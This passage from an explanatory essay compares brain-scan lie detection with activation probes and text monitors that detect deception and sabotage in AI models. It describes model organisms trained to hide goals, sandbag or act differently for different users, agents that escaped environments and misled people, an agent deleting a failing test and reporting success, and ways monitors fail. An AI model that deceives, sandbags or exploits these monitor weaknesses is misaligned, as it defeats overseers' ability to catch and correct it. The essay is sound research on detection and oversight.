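| SHADE-Arena, 700 runs | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena, 3,140 runs | 0.980 | 0.976 |

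The difference was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%. When the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, a large model whose weights are public, one of the probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a text monitor using the model Kimi K3. As with Gao's monitor, the AUROC was a poor guide to performance at a strict threshold.

The researchers set each threshold using the test data, which guarantees a 1% false-positive rate on that data. An operator has to choose the threshold beforehand and may get a different rate. The researchers also had to adapt the question to the setting. In the long BashArena runs, the probes gave too many false positives until the researchers asked specifically about "a hidden side task".

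The text monitors had other disadvantages. Hollinsworth and colleagues left out monitors that read an agent's reasoning, which are the strongest kind, because future models may not reason in readable text. Some of the most capable commercial models also did poorly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests. The agents in the sabotage runs had received explicit instructions to carry out the side task, which the text monitors couldn't read but a probe might pick up because the agents' activations could reflect them. In real sabotage there might be no such instructions.

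Still, the probes matched or beat the text monitors with a small fraction of the compute. The probes were still improving on SHADE-Arena when the researchers ran out of training data, and nearly every probe did better on larger models. These trends are more encouraging than the one in depression research, where larger studies reported lower accuracy.

### What do activations add to the text?

In principle, activations may add nothing. Let x be everything a model has read and written, y whether its last statement is a lie, and h its activations. For one fixed model, h follows from x by arithmetic, so

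P(y | x, h) = P(y | x)

A perfect reader who knew exactly how the model worked could calculate its activations from the text, so seeing them would not change that reader's estimate of the probability of a lie. Nobody could calculate a person's brain activity from a transcript of what that person heard and said.

Real text monitors may receive only part of the text, and they usually have little information about how the model was trained. Suppose two models use the same words to deny having a particular hidden goal, and only one is lying. A text monitor without information about which model wrote each denial must give both the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The activations can differ because the models differ, which is how a probe could reach an AUROC of 0.995 when Hollinsworth and colleagues tested it on such a pair.

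An auditor usually has only one model and no honest version to compare it with. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore also asked individual models about goals they had and goals they didn't have, to see whether false denials scored higher than true ones. They tested eight model organisms, which are AI models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw, in this case a hidden goal that the model denies. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, and 0.81 and 0.83 on two others. In an audit, this method would work only if the auditor thought to ask about the right goal.

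The probe's AUROC was only 0.63 on the eighth model, which had been trained to underperform in mathematics. The researchers suspected that the model didn't believe it had this goal, and so wasn't lying when it denied it. They tested this by including an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation, and the AUROC rose to 0.93.

Another of the eight models had a hidden goal of steering business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, but behaved normally with users on the free tier. When the system prompt described the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a false-positive rate of 2%. When it described the user as being on the free tier, the probe caught 2%, no better than chance. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free-tier user would have cleared it. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model took on a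 different persona with free users, and that this persona, in a sense, believed its denial.

In these tests, a simpler method that requires access only to a model's output probabilities, not its activations, did about as well as the probe. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so the researchers could ask a model whether it had answered truthfully and measure how strongly it favoured "Yes" or "No". Across the eight models, this measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. It did worse than the best probes at catching sabotage at a 1% false-positive rate, so the probes' advantage seems to depend on the task.

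A monitor that read the models' reasoning might also have done well. Hollinsworth and colleagues selected lies that such a monitor had flagged and honest denials that it hadn't, then removed the reasoning before testing the probe. Their result shows that the probe can detect lies from activations when the reasoning is missing, but not that it can detect lies that a monitor reading the reasoning would miss.

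Other studies have found no benefit from internal access. In *"Did you lie?"*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested probes on models with hidden goals, including seven of the eight that Hollinsworth and colleagues later used, and found the probes ineffective. The later success suggests that a negative result can come from a weak probe. An auditor might therefore clear a dishonest model because the probe was badly trained.

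In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent audit models with hidden behaviours. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, tools that used the models' internals didn't improve the agent's performance. Seth and Sankarapu cite a more favourable experiment, in which teams of researchers competed to discover a model's hidden objective. Teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team that had access to neither the model's internals nor the data. Because that team lacked both, the comparison doesn't show how much access to the internals helped.

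## How can a detector be validated without confirmed cases?

To count a detector's mistakes, researchers have to know which test cases are truly positive. The reference standard is the best independent method available for finding this out. For amyloid scans it was an autopsy, and for depression it is a clinician's diagnosis. There is no agreed standard for deception by an AI model.

### How often do psychiatrists agree?

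A classifier for depression learns from scans that clinicians have labelled, and researchers then test it against more labels of the same kind. Wrong diagnoses therefore affect both training and testing. Random errors in the training set make the pattern harder to learn, though a larger set can partly make up for that. Consistent errors are worse because the classifier learns to repeat them. Errors in the test set distort the score no matter how much data there is.

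*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) measured how well clinicians agree when they use the criteria in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. At 11 academic centres, two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient in their usual way, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The results are kappa values, which correct for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

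Here pₒ is the share of patients on whom the clinicians agree, and pₑ is the share on whom they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 |

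At the Houston site, clinicians diagnosed depression in 36% of patients, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.25. If one clinician diagnosed depression, the chance that a second clinician did too was 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.64, or 52%. For post-traumatic stress disorder at the same site, that chance was 82%. Agreement also varied between sites, with a kappa for bipolar I disorder of 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio.

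*The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, calls the figure for depression "obviously a problem". It points to criteria that cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment. It also notes that each clinician interviewed the patient only once, and that a doctor who sees a patient for months may reach a more reliable diagnosis. Labels in imaging studies are probably better than these figures suggest, since many studies use trained interviewers and exclude unclear cases. But agreement doesn't guarantee that a diagnosis is correct, just as two doctors can agree that a patient has a fever without knowing which disease is causing it.

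### A perfect test with imperfect labels

Suppose a scan detects an illness perfectly, but clinicians mislabel 15% of the people they see, whether ill or healthy. Formulas from Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, give the accuracy that the scan would appear to have among 1,000 people:

| | Half are ill | One in ten is ill |
|---|---|---|
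| People truly ill | 500 | 100 |
| People labelled ill | 500, of whom 75 are healthy | 220, of whom 135 are healthy |
| Apparent sensitivity | 425/500 = 85% | 85/220 = 39% |
| Apparent specificity | 425/500 = 85% | 765/780 = 98% |

When an illness is rare, most of the people labelled ill are healthy. Each time a scan correctly clears one of them, it is counted as missing a case. If three in five of the people labelled ill are healthy, a perfect scan appears to miss three in five cases.

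An error rate of 15% is plausible. If two clinicians each mislabeled 15% of people, independently and in a sample that was half ill, their kappa would be 0.49, close to the kappa for schizophrenia. The kappa for depression would correspond to an error rate of about 24%.

Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, treat diagnoses as a "silver" rather than a gold standard. For equal numbers of patients and healthy people, their formula amounts to

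observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

where a is the classifier's true accuracy and e is the share of wrong labels. The best depression classifier of Winter, Blanke and colleagues had an observed accuracy of 62%. If 15% of the labels were wrong, its true accuracy was about 67%. If 24% were wrong, it was about 73%, which matches their own pessimistic correction.

Sherwin's formulas also work in reverse, calculating a test's true accuracy from its apparent accuracy, but they require the sensitivity and specificity of the labels. Sherwin could correct a study of a scan for dementia with Lewy bodies because earlier research had put the clinical criteria's sensitivity at 83% and their specificity at 95%. Nobody can produce such figures for depression without a more accurate standard to check diagnoses against.

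The correction also assumes that errors in the test are independent of errors in the labels. If the two share errors, the test looks better than it is. A classifier that copied every diagnosis, including the wrong ones, would score 100%. *Machine learning for psychiatry* therefore questions whether perfect agreement with clinicians is desirable. It recommends examining the people whose classification disagrees with their diagnosis, since someone labeled healthy but classified as depressed might have mild symptoms that nobody recorded.

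*Opaque ontology* offers some evidence that inaccurate diagnostic labels are part of the problem. Classifiers trained on data from the UK Biobank, a large health study, predicted people's age well and their recorded diagnoses poorly. Age is recorded with almost no errors, but it also affects the brain a great deal, so the comparison can't show how much of the failure was due to inaccurate labels.

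### Lies told on request

Lie-detection researchers can label every statement with certainty by telling volunteers when to lie. But a volunteer who lies on instruction is cooperating with the experimenter and isn't deceiving anyone. According to the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience, many researchers worry that this makes the results irrelevant to real lies. Volunteers usually lie about something trivial that has just happened, whereas a defendant may have told the same lie for years about something that matters a great deal.

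A 2009 experiment by Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton studied lies that people chose to tell. Participants in a scanner predicted coin flips for money, having been told the study was about paranormal ability. In some rounds they kept their prediction private and reported afterwards whether it had been right, so they could cheat. Among people who cheated, activity in the prefrontal cortex rose when they took the chance to lie, and rose even more when they passed it up. A detector based on this activity might therefore flag someone who was resisting the temptation to lie.

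This realism made the labels less certain. If someone claims to have predicted 50 of 70 coin flips correctly, roughly 15 of those claims are probably false, because luck would give about 35 correct predictions. The experiment can therefore identify people who probably cheated, but it can't confirm that any particular claim was a lie.

AI researchers often take the same shortcut by telling a model to lie in its system prompt. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested whether detectors that catch such lies also catch lies by models trained to hide something. Median balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on trained ones, little better than guessing, for a probe like the one in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' early study. It fell from 0.81 to 0.65 for a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers the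 question "did you lie in the last message?"

Part of the drop came from thresholds that no longer suited the new cases, since both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75. The kind of lie also mattered, because the first probe did badly even when the researchers prompted one of the trained behaviours, so training can't be its only problem. The other probe did well on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused its decline.

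Cooney and colleagues also found an apparent error in how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' published code set the alarm threshold. Correcting it lowered the probe's sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate from at least 96% to 73%.

### What counts as deception in a model?

A prompted lie may also not be a lie at all. Smith and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to building a detector is the lack of examples that researchers can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty. They give three reasons.

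One difficulty is that deceptive behaviour can be a reflex, as when an opossum plays dead by instinct. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that earlier researchers had trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. The model has probably learned a response to a word and has no aim of making Alice believe anything. To find out, researchers would have to vary what Alice seems to know. If she says she has already looked up the answer and the model still gives the same wrong one, a reflex is the likelier explanation. The distinction matters for scoring because a good detector of strategic deception might correctly ignore a reflex and be marked wrong.

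Another is role-play. MASK, a set of tests of model honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House. Only the agent knows of a breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, so MASK would label the answer dishonest. But Gemini also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When asked who had probably written prompts of this kind, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, though Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have made it suspicious. Still, an actor who says something false on stage isn't trying to fool the audience, so if Gemini was playing a role, a detector of deceptive intent might find nothing.

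The remaining problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. It then said it was Qwen, and they found it very hard to make it say otherwise. When they told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen, one sentence telling it to stop role-playing was enough to make it identify as Gemini again, so the first result wasn't simply obedience. A researcher who knows the model is Gemini would label "I am Qwen" as a lie, although it may be an honest mistake.

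Solving any of the three problems requires working out what a model believes and wants. Observers can often do this with animals, because they know roughly what an animal wants and can infer its beliefs from what it does. With a model, they are unsure of both its beliefs and its wants. In a plain conversation, the model also only makes statements, so observers have no other behavior to compare with them.

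### Ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds and find each useful but insufficient. For example, researchers can label a case as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states a plan to deceive. This works for many current models, but it labels any deception the model doesn't write down as honest. A detector scored against these labels might only be recognising talk of deception.

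Researchers can instead study agents, which leave evidence such as deleted files or altered tests. This evidence proves what an agent did but not why, because an agent can alter a test out of habit or misunderstanding. Researchers can also train a detector on simple lies and hope that it generalises. Smith and colleagues think it might, but to find out they would need confirmed cases, which they don't have.

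One proposed experiment needs no labels for individual lies. Two equally skilled models play a game in which lying helps, so each should win half the time. If researchers give one player a lie detector and that player starts to win more often, the detector must be providing useful information. That information might not be about lying, however. In a game like Werewolf, where some players have a secret role that requires lying, the detector could learn to recognise the role instead.

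The workaround that researchers have since taken furthest is to look for knowing falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing a statement if it meets any of three criteria:

- **Contextual evidence:** the conversation clearly shows that the statement is true, for example in the output of a tool.
- **Neutral elicitation:** the model makes the statement when researchers remove some pressure to deny it and change as little else as possible.
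- **Training:** the model did well on training data that it could have mastered only by taking the statement as true.

A model that then asserts the opposite has told a knowing falsehood, even if the assertion happens to be correct.

They trained their probes almost entirely on contextual falsehoods, because anyone can check the labels by reading the transcripts, and the same transcripts can be used for many models. They made about three-quarters of the examples by taking an existing conversation, whose last answer was known to be true or false, and adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The lie is "Yes" after a false answer and "No" after a true one. When Claude Fable 5 checked a sample, it disagreed with an estimated 0.74% of the labels. This check relied on another AI model's judgement, but people can at least compare such judgements with the text.

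In one way, these examples are even less like real lies than those in the studies that preceded the coin-flip study. Other models or the researchers wrote nearly all of them, so the model under test was usually reading a lie it had not chosen to tell. The probes still worked on beliefs that the text didn't reveal, including most of the hidden goals described earlier.

The probes also worked in an experiment that used neutral elicitation. The researchers kept only quiz questions that a model answered the same way all ten times, then added a hint that pointed to another answer. When the model switched, they asked whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. "Yes" is false here even if the hint changed the model's mind, which avoids part of the problem with Gemini and Qwen. On all but the smallest Qwen models, the most elaborate probe detected these falsehoods almost perfectly,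 but so did a simple measure of the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No".

### What a falsehood detector leaves out

The definition used by Hollinsworth and colleagues is the strongest reply to Smith and colleagues, because it replaces a question about motives with one that researchers can often answer. When Gemini plays a secret agent and falsely reassures the President about a breach, its statement counts as a knowing falsehood because the prompt mentions the breach, whether or not Gemini treated the scene as fiction. Hollinsworth and colleagues used MASK conversations to build their training data. Their definition determines how to label a statement, but it can't show that a model processes fiction and real lies in the same way.

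The criteria can also conflict. When a prompt tells Gemini that it is Qwen, the contextual evidence implies that Gemini believes it is Qwen, but its training implies that it believes it is Gemini. Since either criterion is enough, both "I am Qwen" and "I am Gemini" could count as knowing falsehoods.

A falsehood detector also misses deception through true statements. Suppose an AI agent deletes a failing test and reports that all the remaining tests passed. The report is true but deceives the user. An operator can sometimes address this by asking whether the agent deleted any tests, which forces it to confess or lie. The follow-up questions in Hollinsworth and colleagues' monitor serve this purpose, but a vague question may let the agent give another true but misleading answer.

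### Can model organisms replace autopsies?

An autopsy was a good reference standard because pathologists could see the plaques without using the scan, and because the plaques had formed naturally. With a model organism, researchers know that a flaw is present because they put it there, but they can be certain only of how they trained the model, not of what it believes.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to deny a goal might do so by reflex or sincerely believe the denial. In either case, a detector would be correct not to flag the denial, but the researchers would record a miss.

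They therefore built 13 organisms of their own. For each one, they wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, collected the model's responses under that prompt, had another model edit them lightly, and trained the original model on the edited responses without the prompt. As a check, they kept only test cases in which the model's reasoning showed the hidden belief.

Because training could have taught the model to write such reasoning without believing it, the researchers also tested whether it acted on the belief in new situations. One organism was trained to believe that its user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender, it used the feminine. Across such questions, organisms of this kind acted on the intended belief 60% of the time with one base model and 78% with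 a newer one. The organisms couldn't be expected to reach 100%, because many questions had acceptable answers that didn't depend on gender.

This is the closest equivalent to an autopsy in the AI research described here, because the evidence comes from the model's behavior and doesn't depend on the probe. But it shows only what the model assumes while translating, and the model might assume something else when it makes a denial.

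Unlike autopsies, this kind of validation is also circular, because researchers must detect a lie by some other means to prove that an organism is lying. They can therefore only build organisms whose lies are already detectable somehow. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, a detector that read the models' reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie. The most important lies may be impossible to confirm with current methods.

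Model organisms are therefore more like phantoms, the objects with known contents that hospitals use to check scanners, than like autopsies. A scanner that fails to find what is in the phantom needs repair, but it may still miss a tumour after passing the test. Researchers can use model organisms to compare detectors and expose weak ones, but not to measure how sensitive a detector is to flaws that nobody planted.

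### Flaws that researchers did not plant

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) examines dishonesty that lie-detection researchers did not design. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misrepresent certain political subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The researchers wrote 90 questions on these subjects and used an uncensored model to compile more than 1,500 relevant facts.

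The censored models sometimes answered truthfully, which suggests that they contain more information than their answers usually reveal. In ten attempts at each question, one model gave 26% of the facts. After training on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it gave 73%. That training contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier.

The researchers also trained probes on pairs of identical statements, one following an instruction to give accurate information and the other an instruction to give false information. The probes could detect many of the censored models' false answers. They were about as accurate as asking the model to judge its own answer, presented as someone else's, for one model and less accurate for the other. Hollinsworth and colleagues later reported AUROCs of at least 0.98 on the same questions for all but the smallest model they tested,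 but they used only answers that an AI judge had rated as almost certainly truthful or almost certainly deceptive. The FDA's advisers had criticised the first florbetapir study for a similar lack of in-between cases.

These censored models are a useful step beyond model organisms, but they differ in three ways from a model that has acquired a goal by accident and hides it. Developers trained the censorship into them deliberately, they may be reciting an official position by reflex, and anyone with an uncensored source can check their answers without a probe.

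Smith and colleagues thought in 2025 that models might not yet deceive strategically in natural settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite incidents from 2026 in which AI agents escaped from restricted environments, hacked companies and tried to mislead people. Investigators would still have to rule out reflex and misunderstanding in each case, but they can check what an agent said against logs of what it did. Unlike a pathologist, they can also rerun the same model on the same transcript and record every activation.

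Researchers could use such cases to test whether organisms are a fair substitute. They would fix a probe and its threshold using organisms alone, then apply both unchanged to confirmed natural cases and to honest runs of similar tasks. If sensitivity and the false-alarm rate stayed about the same across several models and kinds of flaw, organisms could serve as a reference standard where natural cases are scarce. Similarly, once autopsies had confirmed the accuracy of brain scans, the scans became a convenient standard for evaluating Alzheimer's blood tests.

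It would also help to make organisms by several methods and test each probe on organisms made by a method not used in its training. Cooney and colleagues made all 13 of their organisms from two closely related models using one procedure, and they warn that real lying could emerge at any stage of training, with different internal signs.

Even naturally occurring cases of deception would be a biased sample, because investigators can confirm only those that somebody notices. As a partial remedy, Cooney and colleagues suggest training models specifically to evade the detector. This would measure how well the detector works on lies that are harder to catch than any confirmed so far.

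## Does the detector read the property or something that accompanies it?

Even with correct labels, a detector can pick up something that accompanies the property instead of the property itself. If all the liars in an experiment are nervous and all the honest people are calm, a detector of nervousness will appear to detect lies perfectly, but it will wrongly flag an honest person who is afraid of the scanner. Brain researchers ran into several versions of this problem, and most of them also affect probes.

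### Reasoning backwards from brain activity

In a typical imaging experiment, people do something, such as read, while researchers record which brain regions become active. Lie detection requires the opposite inference, from an active region to what the person must be doing. Psychologists call this reverse inference, and Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, worked out how much it can show. In one of Poldrack's examples, researchers found that the striatum, a region that responds to reward, was more active in rats suckling their pups than in rats given cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding. That conclusion would follow only if little besides reward activated the striatum.

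Let M be a mental process and A activity in some region. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the process once a scan has shown the activity:

P(M | A) = P(A | M) P(M) / [P(A | M) P(M) + P(A | not M) P(not M)]

The important quantity is P(A | not M), how often the region is active when the process is absent. Poldrack estimated it for Broca's area, a region famous for its role in language, from a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons:

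| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 19.1% of the language comparisons and 8.5% of the others, so activity there multiplies the odds of language processing by about 2.3. This would raise an initial 50% probability of language processing to 69%, but a 20% probability only to 36%. By the usual convention, a ratio below 3 is weak evidence. The ratio was higher for a smaller region, at 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide, and lower for a larger one. These figures are rough because the database sorted experiments into broad categories.

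The brain regions that lie-detection studies most often report are not specific to lying. According to the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience, they also become active when people plan, pay attention, hold something in memory or stop themselves from acting. Lying usually takes more effort than telling the truth, so a scan may detect the effort rather than the lie.

The same calculation gives a ratio of about 31 for Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe, which caught 94% of one model's false denials and flagged 3% of another model's honest ones. That is far higher than the ratio for Broca's area, but it applies only to honest denials like those they tested. The ratio could be much lower for a model that is writing fiction or honestly discussing deception.

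### What else differs between the groups?

A confound is something other than the property of interest that differs between the groups and could explain the result. Head movement is a common confound in scanning. It shifts brain tissue from one voxel to another, which changes the signal, so if patients fidget more than healthy volunteers, a classifier can learn to recognise fidgeting. Medication is another, since many drugs alter blood flow, and a classifier that compares medicated patients with unmedicated volunteers may be detecting the drug.

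Lie-detection experiments also had confounds. In the ring-and-watch test, someone who stole the ring has handled and hidden it, so they remember it better than the watch. A 2012 study suggested that memory rather than lying might explain many of the published results. In a 2008 experiment, the critical item produced brain activity whether or not the participant was lying about it, perhaps because it stood out from the other items.

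A 2011 study by Giorgio Ganis and colleagues supports this explanation. They showed people a series of dates and detected deception about one of them with 100% accuracy. When they told participants to make a tiny finger or toe movement whenever an irrelevant date appeared, accuracy fell to 33%. The trick presumably worked because it gave the irrelevant dates some significance too, and that would not affect a detector that responded only to lying.

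### Findings made of noise

Some brain-imaging findings were due to chance. A scan can contain 130,000 voxels, and researchers often test each one separately. If they count a voxel as active when chance alone would produce its result one time in 1,000, they should expect about 130 false findings.

In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what the people were feeling. Without a correction for the number of tests, a cluster of voxels in the salmon's brain cavity seemed to respond to the photographs. After either of two standard corrections, no voxels did, even at lenient thresholds. Between 60% and 75% of the fMRI studies in the five journals the team checked for 2008 had made such a correction.

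*Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that the salmon study's message was that researchers should correct for multiple tests. People often cite the study more broadly, as proof that fMRI is unreliable.

Corrections can fail, however. Many studies look for clusters, groups of neighbouring voxels that all pass a first threshold, and then check whether a cluster is larger than chance would produce. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested this method on scans of 499 healthy people who were resting rather than doing a task. They invented task timings, divided the people into random groups and ran 3 million analyses, in which any apparent effect of the task had to be false. The software should have reported a false effect in 5% of analyses, but they found rates of up to 70%.

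Nichols and his coauthors wrote that the cluster method's failures called some 40,000 studies into question. According to Discover's *Cluster Failure*, an article on the dispute, Nichols later explained that 40,000 was the number of all fMRI studies and estimated that about 10% were at high risk. Another 33% had made no correction. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* replies that the method fails only when the first threshold is too lenient. But lenient thresholds remained common. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found that 142 of 270 studies using the cluster method had either chosen a more lenient threshold than experts recommend or not reported their threshold.

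### Seventy teams and one dataset

Researchers also make many defensible choices when they analyze brain scans, such as how much to smooth the images. The Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study (2020) measured how much these choices matter. *fMRI data of mixed gambles* describes the scans, which came from 108 people who decided whether to accept gambles that could win or lose them money. Seventy teams received the same scans and had up to 100 days to say whether each of nine hypotheses about particular brain regions was correct.

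No two teams analysed the data in the same way. *The Failure of Blobology* reports that 84% of teams answered yes to one hypothesis and about 6% did so for the least supported ones, so most teams agreed on those. For five of the nine hypotheses, between roughly 20% and 40% of teams answered yes. A reader of only one team's paper would not have known that another competent team might well have reported the opposite.

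Taylor and colleagues think this result sounds worse than it is. Before the teams applied their thresholds, most of their brain maps showed similar patterns and differed mainly in strength. The thresholds turned small differences in strength into a yes from one team and a no from another. Taylor and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they removed one person from a group analysis of these data, which in one case cut the number of significant clusters by a quarter.

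Researchers are less likely to mistake noise for a finding if they test a classifier on people it wasn't trained on, because the same noise is unlikely to recur in new people. They can still be fooled if they try many versions and report only the best. But this test doesn't rule out confounds. If the new patients take the same drug as the old ones, a classifier that detects the drug's effects will pass.

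### Probes on networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the salmon experiment on BERT, a small language model from 2018. The researchers replaced BERT's trained weights with random numbers, so the resulting network had learned nothing about language. They ran film reviews through it and trained a probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe still did better than guessing.

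Even in a random network, each word produces its own list of numbers, and later layers scramble these lists without erasing them. The probe can therefore learn for itself that the numbers for "dreadful" tend to go with bad reviews.

A fair test therefore compares the trained model with random versions of itself. The researchers trained probes on 100 random copies of BERT and calculated

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

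If no random copy does as well as the trained model, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. On 1,000 sentences from film reviews, the probe beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained model, but it was not statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies at any layer. In a second task, labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

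A third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using another small model. The numbers the model assigns to words before any further processing already explained about 45% of the variation in location. The last trained layers did significantly better than random ones, so in this task the trained layers had added information that helped the prediction.

These results show that a probe's accuracy compared with guessing is poor evidence of what a model has computed. If a deception probe did as well on a random network as on the trained one, an operator could replace it with a program that counts words. BERT may still represent something about sentiment, and its later layers did show a rising trend.

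A trained model can also contain information that it never uses. A probe might show that a model represents the user's gender, even though that information has no effect on what the model writes. Cooney and colleagues' French translation test was useful because it checked for an effect on behaviour.

### A compliance detector that ignores the rule

Companies have started to use automatic detectors to check whether their AI systems follow written rules, such as data protection law. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested whether such detectors take any notice of the rule. (Seth and Sankarapu, who want auditors to use evidence from model internals, are among the co-authors.)

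Their own probe averages a model's activations over compliant cases and over violations, then scores a new case by where it falls between the two averages. They tried it on cases from 20 areas of regulation, each with a rule and a description of what someone did. They then changed the text and fitted the probe again:

| Text the model received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Description with the correct rule | 0.952 |
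| Description with no rule | 0.955 |
| Description with a rule from another area | 0.955 |
| Rule with no description | 0.563 |

Removing the rule made no difference, apparently because the descriptions of violations sounded bad enough on their own. A sentiment detector built from film reviews had an average AUROC of 0.914 on the same task. Sadhu and colleagues had decided beforehand that their probe should clearly beat the best simple method in at least 12 of the 20 areas, but it did so in 11.

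To separate the rule from the description, they wrote 200 sets of four cases. A set might look like this:

| | Data kept for 400 days | Data kept for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: delete within 90 days | Violation | Compliant |
| Rule: keep for at least 90 days | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each description appears once with each outcome, so a detector has to combine the rule with the description. Without refitting, the probe had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.54, depending on the model. The best probe trained on these cases reached 0.67, and it classified all four cases correctly in 11% of sets, compared with 6% for guessing. A language model that had to answer immediately did no better than chance. When it could reason step by step, its AUROC rose to 0.849, and it got all four cases right in about three-quarters of a sample of 40 sets. The sample is small, but it shows the task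 is possible.

Another detector, Latent Policy Guard, is a separate model that receives the rule as part of its input. It correctly identified the applicable clause in more than 90% of cases. But when Sadhu and colleagues replaced a violated rule with one that permitted the same conduct, it changed its verdict only 7% of the time. An auditor who saw it cite the right clause would naturally but wrongly assume that it had applied the clause.

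Such a detector might still help a company find suspicious cases for a person to review. It couldn't show that the company had complied with a particular law, and its output would hardly change if the law changed.

Deception probes don't necessarily have this weakness. The follow-up questions that Hollinsworth and colleagues used for training have a similar crossed structure, so neither the word "Yes" nor the earlier answer alone reveals the lie.

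### Changing an activation to see what happens

Researchers can test a network in ways that would be impossible with a brain, such as rerunning it on the same input or changing one word and comparing the activations. A copy of BERT with random weights has exactly the same structure as the original and receives the same text, which makes it a much closer control than a dead salmon is for a living person. These controls also take little compute, since twenty random copies are enough to reach the usual 5% standard of significance.

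The most informative check is to intervene. In activation patching, researchers run a model on one prompt and save its activations. They then run it on a second prompt and replace a chosen activation with the saved one. Suppose the first prompt asks for the capital of France and the second for the capital of Italy. If the model now answers "Paris" to the second question, the activation affects the answer and carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Surgeons can similarly intervene by stimulating the exposed brain, but they can't insert activity saved from another occasion.

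Patching can mislead when a network has several ways to do the same thing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1, and copies it to two internal units, A and B. Its output is 1 if either unit is 1:

Y = A or B

When X is 1, switching off A leaves the output at 1 because B is still on, and switching off B does the same. A researcher who tests the units one at a time could conclude that neither matters. Another who switches off B and finds that the network still works might conclude that A is the mechanism, but could have concluded the same about B by switching off A instead. A better test is to set A to 1 when X is 0. The output changes to 1, which shows that A influences it, and the same test works for B.

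In a large network, nobody knows in advance which combinations to test. Researchers have seen language models compensate after losing a component that had seemed important, and they call this the hydra effect. If a monitor tracks A and further training suppresses A, the same redundancy could let the model deceive through B undetected. A patch can also make a component seem to matter when it doesn't, by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

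Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, describes a small group of attention heads in a Qwen model that passed several tests but failed a harder one. These heads, which move information between tokens, seemed to control whether the model added or subtracted times. Removing them damaged the model's answers, and probes could read information about the task from them. For the most important head, restoring the original activations while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Someone who saw only these results could easily have concluded that this head carried the instruction to add or subtract.

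Quirke then moved the head's activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which made the addition prompt's answer about 3.4 times as likely. But in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, the same step made the first prompt's answer about 3.8 times as likely. The activations seem to have carried the general context of a prompt, not the instruction to add. Quirke ran the full test on only about half of the planned combinations of model and task, so instructions of this kind may exist elsewhere in these models.

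### When is prediction enough?

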